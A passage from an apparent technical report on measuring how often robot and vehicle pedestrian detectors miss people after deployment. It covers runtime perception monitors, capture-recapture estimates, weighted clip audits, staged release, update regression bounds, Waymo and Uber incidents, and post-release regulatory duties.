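A late first detection can also be a sign of a miss. Suppose a robot usually detects people at eight metres, but one person first appears in the log at one and a half. Either that person stepped out from behind something, or the detector missed them earlier. A lidar map of the surroundings can often show whether anything blocked the view. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which a detector first found a pedestrian when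 the car was 2.5 seconds from a possible collision, then lost them about a quarter of a second later. Logging first detections would reveal the initial delay, and checking for gaps would reveal the second miss if the detector found the pedestrian again.

### Replaying recordings through a larger model

A robot that processes ten frames per second has a tenth of a second for each. An offline computer can take much longer, so engineers can run the recorded video through a larger detector at full resolution. The offline software can also use later frames to find a person once they are close and easy to see, then track them backwards to the moment they came into view. Replay can therefore reveal people whom the robot detected late or never detected, but not people whom the camera did not capture.

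If the larger model also finds nobody, this is only weak evidence that nobody was there, because Gottschalk and colleagues found that even networks with different architectures can share many errors. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that small models that answer questions about images said "no" or "zero" when they failed to notice distant people, and their accuracy fell below that of guessing. Almost all of them were right nearly every time on images without people. It therefore makes sense to review a clip when such a model answers "yes", but not to discard one just because it answers "no". Larger models may miss fewer distant people, but an engineer would have to measure this before relying on them.

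### Stops, contacts and staff reports

If a robot has both a laser scanner and a camera, reviewers can look for missed people by checking every stop that the scanner triggered while the camera's detector reported nobody. Many of these stops will be for pallets, but reviewers can sort them quickly because the time and place of each stop are known. This method can find only people who crossed the scanning plane.

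Bumper contacts and emergency stop presses are stronger evidence but much rarer. If one in 100 missed detections ends in contact, a log of contacts omits the other 99, including those in which the person stepped aside at the last moment.

Staff reports fill part of this gap, since a worker who has to jump out of the way knows the robot did not slow down. But a worker with their back turned may not notice, and a visitor or child is unlikely to know whom to tell. Workers may also stop reporting near misses once they get used to them, so a fall from ten reports a month to two can mean either that the detector has improved or that people are reporting less.

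### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the detector and warns when the detector's output is probably wrong. The warning can slow the robot down or mark a clip for review. Of three recent monitors, one uses the detector's internal signals, one uses the conditions around the robot, and one uses movement in the image.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare two descriptions of the same image. One comes from the internal layers of the person detector, a YOLOv8 network. The other comes from DINO, a general-purpose network that learned to describe images without labels. Two encoders convert each description into a list of 64 numbers, e1 and e2, and the monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

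s = (e1 · e2) / (|e1| · |e2|)

To train the encoders, the team ran the detector on about 64,000 images of people from COCO and labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector had missed anyone in it. The encoders learned to produce similar lists for safe images and dissimilar ones for unsafe images, while the detector and DINO stayed unchanged. In use, the monitor rejects any image with a score below 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always score close to zero, so the monitor should also reject images unlike any in the training data.

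*LFA* (2026) trains a related monitor with the same kind of label, which marks a frame as an error if the detector missed any object. Earlier monitors learned to predict a frame's mean average precision, which can barely drop when the detector misses one person.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on 2,693 images containing 10,777 people. The detector alone found 64.3% of them. The team set the monitor's threshold to wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. Among the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people.

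These figures also give an upper limit on how many misses the monitor overlooked. The detector found about 6,930 people in total. Even if all of them were in accepted images, those images contained at most about 8,200 people, including 1,270 the detector missed. That is a third of all the misses, so at least two thirds were in images the monitor rejected.

Three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar images did much worse: between 65.1% and 65.5% of people in the images they accepted were found. This is hardly better than having no monitor, because detectors often miss people in ordinary pictures. The new monitor's advantage shrinks when the images change. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unusual kinds of image, including cartoons and tattoos, the average share found was 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds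 of image, which contradicts its results.

The monitor would raise too many false alarms to control the brakes. If it wrongly rejected 5% of frames at ten frames per second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. It is better suited to selecting clips, although it flags a whole image without showing where the missed person is. DINO also takes a lot of computing time, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames.

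Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, predict misses from the conditions in which the camera is working. Their software groups driving images by weather, type of scene, time of day, blur, brightness and contrast. Each group has a typical example p and a spread σ, and the degree to which new conditions o belong to the group is

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

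An image can belong only partly to a group, which is why the method is called fuzzy. A rule for each group predicts whether the detector will work reliably. From 6,127 images, the software formed ten groups and predicted errors in two of them, including one that represents dark city streets on clear nights. Engineers can read and check these rules, and the team used them to write a list of permitted operating conditions.

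As a warning system, the monitor performed poorly. In tests under the permitted conditions, the detector missed an object and the monitor flagged it in 1.75% of images. In another 39.68%, the detector missed an object and the monitor did not react. It therefore overlooked about 96% of the images with a miss, and it raised a false alarm in about 2.5% of the others. (The rates are approximate, because the figures for the five monitors in the comparison imply different numbers of misses.)

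The monitor did no better on the most dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car directly ahead. It flagged none of them, though there were only about 11 such images. A neural network in the same comparison caught about 85% of these errors but raised false alarms in 77% of all images. Salvi and colleagues attribute their monitor's small benefit to having already excluded the bad conditions, but that is hard to reconcile with the detector still missing something in about 40% of images. A more likely reason is that weather and brightness describe the whole image, while a miss usually depends on one object in it. The tests also involved road objects in general rather than people.

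Lyssenko and colleagues use optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of an image from one frame to the next. A person walking past a camera produces a fairly steady flow. If it changes abruptly just as the detector stops reporting the person, the detector may have lost someone who is still there. The check has four steps:

1. Extrapolate the person's box to the current frame from at least two detections in the previous five frames.
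2. Calculate the median sideways flow inside the box for each frame.
3. Fit a straight line to these values and add up the deviations from it, ε (presumably without their signs, since signed deviations would cancel out).
4. Compare ε with the change in the length of the box's diagonal, Δd, because a growing box also changes the flow.

After normalising both values, the software calculates the credibility score:

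c-flow = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δd/ε))

A score close to zero suggests a miss. The team tested the check on 142 pedestrian tracks from the driving dataset Argoverse. For pedestrians less than two seconds from a possible collision, a threshold of 0.1 flagged 88% of the misses and at most 1% of the correct detections. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 94% to 100% of the misses and up to 2% of the correct detections. These results used the annotators' boxes for the missed people. With extrapolated boxes, the software flagged about 97% of the misses it had flagged using the annotators' boxes.

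The check needs earlier detections, so it cannot find someone the detector has never found. Its false alarm rate was also measured only on people the detector had found correctly, which leaves out people who are hidden from view. A person who disappears behind a lorry also causes an abrupt change in flow, and a warehouse robot would meet such cases at the end of every aisle.

| Monitor | Misses overlooked | False alarms |
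|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | at most a third of missed people | 5% of images without a miss |
| Salvi and colleagues | about 96% of images with a missed object | about 2.5% of images without one |
| Lyssenko and colleagues, threshold 0.1 | 12% of misses close to a collision | up to 1% of correct detections |
| Lyssenko and colleagues, threshold 0.3 | 0% to 6% of misses close to a collision | up to 2% of correct detections |

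The rates measure different things, so the table is not a ranking. The flow check has the lowest rates partly because it has the easiest task, noticing when a previously detected person is lost. Developers do not always publish such rates. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) presents a monitor for camera and lidar perception, but evaluates it only qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory.

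### Estimating how many people both sensors missed

All these signals reveal misses, but a miss rate must also include the people whom none of them revealed. Biologists use a standard method called capture-recapture for a similar problem. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and it applies to any search by two or more people or systems.

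A biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and later making a second catch. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) gives an example with seven marked fish. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained 40% of all the fish, so there are about 7/0.4, or roughly 17, in total.

For a robot, the two catches are the people found by the camera and by the lidar. Suppose the camera finds 950 people during a shift and the lidar 900, and 870 people are on both lists. The camera found 870 of the lidar's 900 people, or 96.7%. If it found the same share of everyone, the total number of people, N, is

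N = 950 · 900 / 870 ≈ 983

The two sensors together found 950 + 900 − 870 = 980 people, leaving about three that neither sensor found. The same calculation gives miss rates of 3.3% for the camera and 8.4% for the lidar.

The estimate assumes that the two sensors miss people independently. People who are hard for both to find, perhaps because a shelf hides their legs, rarely appear on either list. The people on the lidar's list are then easier to find than average, and the camera's success with them exaggerates its success with everyone. This makes the estimated total too low. The following results all fit the counts of 950, 900 and 870 equally well:

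| Failure correlation | People missed by both | Miss rate of the two sensors together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 0.16 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 0.31 | 29 | 2.9% |

The last two correlations come from Cao and colleagues' measurements on nuScenes, one for all objects within ten metres and the other for pedestrians at any distance. An evaluator cannot tell from the robot's counts which row is correct, because that depends on the number of people on neither list. Without other evidence about the correlation, the evaluator should treat the three people as a lower estimate.

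The lists must also be made separately. According to the knowledge-base survey, the second sample must come from the real world, not from the first list. If the lidar software searches only where the camera has already reported someone, the two lists will agree almost perfectly, and the method will estimate that almost no one was missed.

Matching the lists causes errors in the other direction. If the software fails to match ten of the 870 pairs because the sensors place the same person too far apart, the overlap falls to 860 and the estimated total rises to 994. *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by tracking the objects and then clustering the tracks from different sensors.

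### Learning miss rates from several sensors

Capture-recapture assumes every reported person is real, which is wrong when sensors raise false alarms. A related method for automated vehicles estimates misses and false alarms together. Berk, Schubert and colleagues describe it in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2018), a German paper from Audi and the Technical University of Munich.

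The method looks at one area that several sensors cover. At each moment, each sensor either reports an object there or doesn't, so three sensors can produce eight patterns of reports. Nobody knows whether an object was really there, but the frequency of each pattern Y depends on that hidden fact:

P(Y) = p · P(Y | object) + (1 − p) · P(Y | no object)

Here p is the probability that the area contains an object. The software searches for the values of p and each sensor's error rates that best explain the observed frequencies. For example, if two sensors report an object and the third does not, the third has usually missed it.

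Three sensors are the minimum if their errors are independent. The frequencies of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent, which matches the seven unknowns: p, three miss rates and three false alarm rates. Two sensors give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Any correlation between the sensors adds more unknowns, so the evaluator needs more sensors or additional assumptions. Berk and colleagues state that the method produces the correct rates only if its model of the dependence between sensor errors is adequate.

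In a simulated experiment, the method recovered the known error rates. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) then tested it on real data from five sensors with overlapping fields of view. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as those from labelled data, though they did not match exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used data from Waymo, an operator of driverless taxis. The estimates were close in some cases but were not robust to changes in the method's parameters.

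An estimate of the right order of magnitude could be enough to notice that one sensor in a fleet has become much worse than the others. But it can still be several times too high or too low, which is too imprecise to decide whether a detector meets a strict limit. The method estimates the miss rate for objects of any kind, so a robot maker would have to adapt it to people.

### Auditing random clips

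Human reviewers can estimate a miss rate without a model of how the sensors fail if they watch a random sample of recordings. Suppose the example fleet of 1,000 robots records everything for one ten-hour day, producing 600,000 one-minute clips that contain 100,000 encounters. Reviewers watch 3,600 clips chosen at random, which takes 60 hours at normal speed. They see 600 encounters, including six in which the robot did not perceive the person in time. The estimated miss rate is 1%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2%.

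Most of this time goes on clips in which nothing happens, so it is tempting to review only the clips that a monitor or another signal has flagged. Suppose the signals flag 6,000 of the 600,000 clips, and reviewers watch a random sample from each group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 6,000 | 594,000 |
| Clips reviewed | 600 | 2,970 |
| Encounters in reviewed clips | 500 | 475 |
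| Missed encounters in reviewed clips | 60 | 2 |
| Weight of each reviewed clip | 10 | 200 |
| Estimated encounters in all clips | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Estimated missed encounters in all clips | 600 | 400 |

The flagged clips give a miss rate of 60/500, or 12%, which is far too high because misses are more common in flagged clips. Dividing the 600 estimated misses among flagged clips by all 100,000 encounters gives 0.6%, which is too low because it leaves out the 400 in unflagged clips. Pooling all the reviewed clips gives 62/975, or 6.4%, but this number depends mostly on how many flagged and unflagged clips the reviewers watched.

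The correct estimate weights each clip by the inverse of its chance of selection, π. Reviewers watched one flagged clip in ten, so each of these represents ten clips. They watched one in 200 of the others, so each of those represents 200:

miss rate = Σ (missed encounters in clip i / π_i) / Σ (all encounters in clip i / π_i)

The sums run over all the reviewed clips and give 1,000/100,000, or 1%, the same as in the purely random audit. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) describes the equivalent practice in remote sensing, where analysts check a sample from each category of a map and use the errors they find to correct the whole map. The study applies this to detections of rooftop solar panels and reports the uncertainty of each correction.

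Flagging clips hardly makes the estimate more precise in this example. The upper confidence bound is about 1.9%, compared with 2% for the random audit, because 400 of the estimated 1,000 misses are extrapolated from just two clips. But flagging does provide more examples for improving the detector, since reviewers find 62 missed encounters instead of six.

Weights also cannot correct for clips that have no chance of selection. If the robots save video only when the detector reports a person, nobody will review the encounters in which it reported no one. To avoid this, the robots can choose their recording times at random before the shift begins.

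A random audit works well for miss rates of around 1% but not for very rare misses. To check the limit of one miss in ten million encounters this way, reviewers would have to watch at least three million hours of video.

### When reviewers miss people too

Reviewers can overlook the same people as the detector, which makes the estimated miss rate too low. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) measured the share of objects, of any kind, that careful checking still misses in 600 random images from each of several datasets. KITTI's original labels lacked 41.5% of the objects, and 11.6% were still missing after the team corrected the labels. For COCO, the share fell from 13.1% to 6.1%.

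Reviewing a random clip is also harder than reviewing a flagged one. As Penquitt and colleagues point out, someone looking for an overlooked pedestrian has to search the whole image, while someone checking a box only has to decide whether it contains a person. Reviewers will therefore probably overlook more people in unflagged clips, which have the largest weights, than in clips whose flags include a location. If reviewers noticed only 80% of the missed encounters in the unflagged clips, the true number in the example would be about 500 instead of 400, and the miss rate would be 1.1%.

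An evaluator can measure how often reviewers miss people by mixing in clips already known to contain people, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find 40 of 50 known people, the evaluator can divide their count from the other clips by 0.8 to estimate the true number. This estimate is accurate only if the known people are as hard to see as the people in the other clips.

Another way is to give the same clips to two reviewers and apply capture-recapture to their findings. If one finds six missed people and the other finds five, with four in common, they have found seven between them, and the estimated total is 6 · 5 / 4, or 7.5. With such small numbers, the choice of formula matters, and Webster and Kemp show that widely used estimates are often too small. Both reviewers may also overlook people in the same dark corners, which lowers the estimate further.

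*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for estimating the defect rate when two inspectors report only how many defects each found. Knowing which defects both found should make the estimate more precise, so review software should record which people each reviewer found.

### Bandwidth and privacy

Uploading all the video is rarely practical. If a camera produces four megabits of compressed video per second, one robot records 18 gigabytes in ten hours, and a fleet of 1,000 records 18 terabytes. The 3,600 clips for the random audit total only 108 gigabytes, or 108 megabytes per robot. For flagged events, the robot can keep the last few minutes of video in memory and save them only when a signal occurs. This also preserves the moments before a stop or a contact, when the miss happened.

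The recordings show workers, customers and passers-by who may not know that strangers will watch the footage. In the European Union, video of an identifiable person is personal data, so operators need a legal basis for recording it and must limit how long they keep it. If the robot blurs faces before uploading the video, this reduces the intrusion and usually leaves enough of the body visible for a reviewer. But blurring software that must first find people is likely to miss some of the same people as the detector, so faces may remain visible in the clips that matter most for the audit.

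Software on the robot can compare sensors, look for gaps in tracks, and send only the counts. This protects bystanders' privacy better, but nobody can check the counts without some video. Some sites, such as hospitals, may refuse to allow any recording. Their encounters then cannot be selected for the audit, so the audited miss rate applies only to the sites that allowed recording.

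## What field evidence can justify

A robot maker can use field data to decide whether to let a robot drive faster, keep an update or take a fleet out of service. The proposal to release robots on limited test evidence and then monitor them continuously depends on four premises:

1. Tests before release cannot show that dangerous misses are rare enough.
2. A fleet in ordinary use has enough encounters to show it.
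3. The maker can observe the misses, or events that give warning of them.
4. The risk to people stays tolerable while the maker gathers the evidence.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a reason to doubt such a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for it, for example because the tests covered too few situations. The paper's safety case templates include one for changes after release.

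### Releasing a robot on limited evidence

A maker arguably should not release a robot that tests cannot show to be safe. On this view, monitoring lets the maker sell an unproven machine and discover its faults by exposing other people to them.

Tests cannot show a miss rate as low as one in ten million encounters, but they can show a looser limit. After 30,000 staged encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is one in 10,000, or at most one miss per 1,000 hours for a robot with ten encounters an hour. That is far too many if nothing else protects people, but it may be acceptable if a second device catches nearly all of the misses or if the robot is too slow and light to hurt anyone. Tests are therefore not enough to justify using a fast, heavy robot whose camera is its only safeguard.

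For some machines, tests alone may be enough. The tractor in a closed field needed only 3,000 clean encounters, because people hardly ever entered it. Even for the tractor, somebody has to check after release that people enter the field as rarely as the maker assumed.

Test evidence also goes out of date. In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues treat the share of situations outside the tested conditions as something that can only rise over time, because signs, buildings and road users change. They estimate this share from the fleet's past locations and recorded images, and from how often signs have changed before. If it started at their figure of 0.05% and grew by 0.05 percentage points each year, it would reach 0.2% after three years, which is the entire failure probability they allow. Even a perfect test result from before release would then no longer be enough.

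### What a small fleet can learn

The example fleet of 1,000 robots has 100,000 encounters a day, so it needs 300 days without a miss to support the limit of one in ten million. Few makers have a fleet that large. A fleet of 50 robots working the same hours would need more than 16 years, and the maker would have replaced the detector many times by then.

A small fleet can still give a tighter bound on the miss rate than the staged tests did. In 60 days, 50 robots have 300,000 encounters. If the true miss rate were one in 10,000, the upper bound from the staged tests, the robots would miss about 30 people. If a reliable audit found no misses, the upper bound would fall to one in 100,000. That would justify relaxing some restrictions, but it would still be 100 times the strict limit.

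### Near misses as a warning

Missed encounters are hard to observe, so makers often count near misses instead, in which a robot comes dangerously close to someone without touching them. But near misses and injuries may have different causes. In a busy aisle, most near misses might involve workers who cut in front of a robot that detects them. A gentler braking program would then reduce the count without helping the people the robot never detects.

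One remedy is to sort the near misses by whether the robot had perceived the person in time. Another is to check whether the number of near misses predicts later interventions or failures. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes such a check for a broader set of measurements, including near misses, human interventions and failed updates. The evaluator records these at the start of a pilot project and then tests whether they predict later interventions or failures, allowing for how long each robot has operated. If robots with many near misses have no more failures than the rest, the evaluator should stop relying on near misses. Serious injuries are rare, however, so this check can more easily validate a forecast of interventions than a forecast of injuries.

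Near misses are also a poor way to show that a strict limit has been met. Suppose a fleet has 2 near misses per 100,000 encounters, which is 200 times the limit of one missed encounter in ten million. The fleet could meet the limit only if at most one near miss in 200 came from failing to detect the person, and if no missed encounter went unnoticed. Near-miss counts are more useful for detecting change, because the share caused by poor perception only has to stay about the same.

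### Noticing that a detector has got worse

If near misses occur independently at a constant average of λ per batch of encounters, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of at least k in one batch:

P(k or more) = 1 − Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) e^(−λ) · λ^j / j!

With a baseline of 2 per 100,000 encounters, seven or more in the next 100,000 would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Seven near misses are therefore good evidence that something has changed. The reverse does not hold, because a real deterioration often produces fewer than seven. The maker has to choose an alarm level that balances the two errors:

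| Encounters per batch | Alarm at | False alarm if nothing has changed | Alarm if the rate has doubled | Alarm if the rate is five times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 near misses | 14% | 57% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 6 near misses | 1.7% | 21% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 7 near misses | 0.5% | 11% | 87% |
| 500,000 | 18 near misses | 1.4% | 70% | over 99% |
| 1 million | 31 near misses | 1.3% | 94% | over 99% |

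An alarm set at six detects a true doubling in only about 21% of batches. The fleet of 1,000 robots completes a batch in one day, so the alarm would sound about five days after a doubling on average, and there would be a false alarm every two months. A fleet of 50 robots takes 20 days to complete a batch, so the average delay is about three months. Larger batches make a doubling much easier to recognise, but the small fleet would need 200 days to collect a million encounters.

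The right alarm level depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only sends a few clips to a reviewer, the maker can set the level at four and accept a false alarm every week. If it halts the whole fleet, a false alarm every week would soon lead the operator to ignore the alarm.

These probabilities also assume that the maker knows the baseline exactly. Suppose the figure of 2 comes from a single earlier batch of 100,000 encounters. The fleet has then had nine near misses in two equal batches. If nothing had changed, the probability that seven or more would fall in the second batch is 46/512, or about 9%, so the increase is weak evidence of a change. A maker therefore needs a long baseline before a change in the count is strong evidence that the underlying rate has changed.

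An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. The detector may have deteriorated, a lens may be dirty, or the warehouse may have hired temporary staff who walk closer to the robots. All of these deserve attention, but only some require a new detector.

### Bystanders and staged release

The most serious objection to learning in the field is ethical, because the maker gets its data by exposing bystanders to risk. A patient in a drug trial gives consent and can withdraw, but someone who walks past a robot in a park hasn't agreed to anything and may not know that the maker is still finding out how often it misses people.

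It is better to make the first stage safe by means that don't depend on the new detector than to argue that every new machine carries some risk and that a robot may replace a more dangerous one, such as a forklift truck with a tired driver. That argument may be true, but the field data are supposed to provide the comparison, so its result can't be assumed in advance.

A second sensor can protect people the camera misses. Suppose 20 robots together have 2,000 encounters with people a day, and staged tests have shown that the camera misses no more than one person in 10,000. The camera could then miss someone as often as once every five days on average. If a laser scanner stops the robot in 99% of those cases, a miss would leave someone unprotected at most once every 500 days on average.

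The 99% figure must come from tests on people the camera misses, because both sensors can miss the same people. The scanner also reveals some of the camera's misses when it stops the robot. But these stops provide little evidence about whether the scanner could later be removed safely, because they leave out everyone outside its scanning plane.

Low speed is the other common restriction. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 metres per second. It also needs much less warning, because it can stop within about 20 centimetres rather than 1.9 metres if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s².

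A robot's clean record at low speed does not prove that it is safe at full speed, because a slow robot can stop in time after detections that would come too late for a fast one. The maker can correct for this by logging the distance at which the robot first detected each person. Anyone who was in view at 1.9 metres but was first detected closer than that counts as a miss for the higher speed, even if the slow robot stopped in time. Low speed also does not prevent the robot from crushing someone.

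Before each stage, the maker should write down which results permit the next stage and which end the trial, and someone outside the project should be able to stop the fleet. Otherwise the maker will be strongly tempted to explain away the first bad month. Staff in a workplace can also learn about the trial and object, but this is hardly possible for people in a park, so the risk in the first stage has to be low enough that consent would not normally be necessary. Field monitoring cannot justify the first release, but it can justify gradually lifting restrictions afterwards.

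### Evidence after a software update

Strictly, updating the detector resets the count of encounters without a missed detection to zero, but running the new detector on logged encounters restores part of that count.

Let p_old be the old detector's miss probability and q the probability that the new one reacts too late to a person to whom the old one reacted in time. The new detector can fail only if the old one also failed or if the update has made things worse, so

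p_new ≤ p_old + q

If the new detector passes n logged encounters without such a regression, the rule of three gives q ≤ 3/n. Suppose the old detector has completed 30 million encounters without a miss, so its bound is one in ten million. Replaying one million of them successfully gives a bound of about 31 in ten million for the new detector. Replaying all 30 million gives two in ten million. (Each part holds at 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

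The robots can select these recordings themselves, because q concerns only people to whom the old detector reacted. Nobody has to label the people it missed, because the formula counts them as missed by the new detector too. At three seconds of video per encounter and four megabits per second, 30 million encounters take up 45 terabytes. A system processing 1,000 frames per second could replay them in about ten days, whereas new driving would take 300 days.

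A replay is easier than reality because the video shows the old robot slowing down, which gives the new detector extra time that it might not have had. The new version should therefore pass only if it calls for a stop no later than the old one did. Replay also doesn't test the detector with a new camera, at a higher speed or at a new site. To get evidence about current conditions, the maker can run the new detector on the robots without connecting it to the brakes and compare its output with the old detector's.

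If field monitoring later reveals a problem, the maker can reinstall the old version, and the old evidence applies again as long as the surroundings have not changed. Ando therefore says robot makers should report, among other things, whether such rollbacks succeed and how much their regression tests cover.

### A fix that the field data contradicted

Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument for an update into three claims: the agreed change is adequate, the developers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and the infrastructure for making changes is sound. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why a maker has to support each claim separately. That trouble concerned a driving decision rather than the detection of people, but the same argument applies to an updated person detector.

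In December 2025, Waymo reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). The report also states that all affected vehicles had received updated software. This supports the claim that the update was deployed correctly, but it is not evidence that the update was adequate.

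Outsiders supplied much of the evidence on that point. Good Morning America reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations recorded by cameras on its buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district as saying that five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that certain software updates were in place. By 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, was asking Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. There was no sign of improvement, with five violations in less than three weeks after 14 in roughly the first eleven weeks of the school year.

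Another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading pupils in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

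Neither side's figures are a rate. Calculating one requires the number of stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update. The absence of citations is also weaker evidence than a measured rate, because violations can go unrecorded or unreported, and because most American schools close for part of the summer, when the cars would probably meet fewer school buses.

### Collisions with and without a miss

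A collision does not prove that a detector missed someone. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes how she got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road in front of it, beside a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before hitting her. She reported minor injuries.

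Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph before contact. By this account, the car did not fail to detect her, and a car whose detector had perfect recall would still have hit her. Waymo adds that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

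That comparison begins with the car already passing the queue at 17 mph. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a federal inquiry on 28 January, NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. The limit was 15 mph in a zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253, more than the 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. By this rough calculation, a car that began braking at the same place from 15 mph would have stopped short of the point of contact. The calculation shows that driving 2 mph slower could matter as much as a better detector, but because it takes Waymo's speeds as given and ignores the girl's movement, it does not show that the car was at fault.

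The public evidence does not settle the question. In its March 2026 account, the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause, and on 9 November The Straits Times still mentioned NHTSA's inquiry without reporting an outcome. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car has passed through a school zone, how the software detects children and how the company has changed that software. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but no answers, so outsiders cannot check the detection time or calculate a rate of collisions per school-zone trip.

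In the Tempe case, by contrast, investigators did find a failure to recognise a person. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle (Fortune, 2019). It then changed its classification several times and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then it was too late to brake safely.

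The score for this case depends on how the evaluator defines a miss. If any detected object counts as a hit, the system detected Herzberg with ample time to react. If the label has to be "pedestrian", the system missed her throughout, since the NTSB found that it never classified her as one. Either way, it was a missed encounter. A warehouse robot that stops for anything in its protective field would not have needed the right label to stop.

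The case also shows how a second safeguard can fail during a trial. Streetsblog (2019) reports that Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system to prevent stop-and-go driving, and relied on an alarm to alert the test driver. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver, who according to Tempe police had been watching a television show, braked a second later. A protective sensor makes a staged release safer only if it stays on and can stop the machine without human action.

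### Duties after release

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to making field monitoring part of the safety argument. It requires a safety case and safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI links a claim in the safety case to something measurable and sets a threshold. If the measurements cross the threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt, and the maker has to investigate.

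For the example fleet, a claim might be that near misses occur at most twice in 100,000 encounters, with an SPI that triggers a review at six. Another SPI could count the times a person first appeared in the log closer than the robot's stopping distance. UL 4600 leaves the choice of indicators and thresholds to the maker. Bloomfield and colleagues classify it as a standard that sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. An assessor must therefore check that a threshold is strict enough to matter and that the fleet has enough encounters to reach it.

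The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. They must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, to the authorities, generally within 15 days and within ten if someone has died. A near miss without harm does not count as a serious incident, and the Act sets no maximum miss rate.

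These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) in The National Law Review. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. It applies to a robot's person detector if the Act covers the detector directly. For some products, including road vehicles, the EU instead adds AI requirements to those products' own rules.

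The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, adds a requirement for machines to log the safety software versions installed after sale and keep that log for five years. Makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour must also enable recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. With these records, an investigator could at least establish which detector was running when a robot hit someone. However, the regulation provides for using them to show an authority that a machine complies, not for publishing miss rates.

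In the United States, reporting duties depend on the type of machine. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo filed its report on the Santa Monica collision five days after it happened. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the public version, which omits the exact date and the street names. The order does not cover near misses, so it provides little early warning that a detector has got worse.

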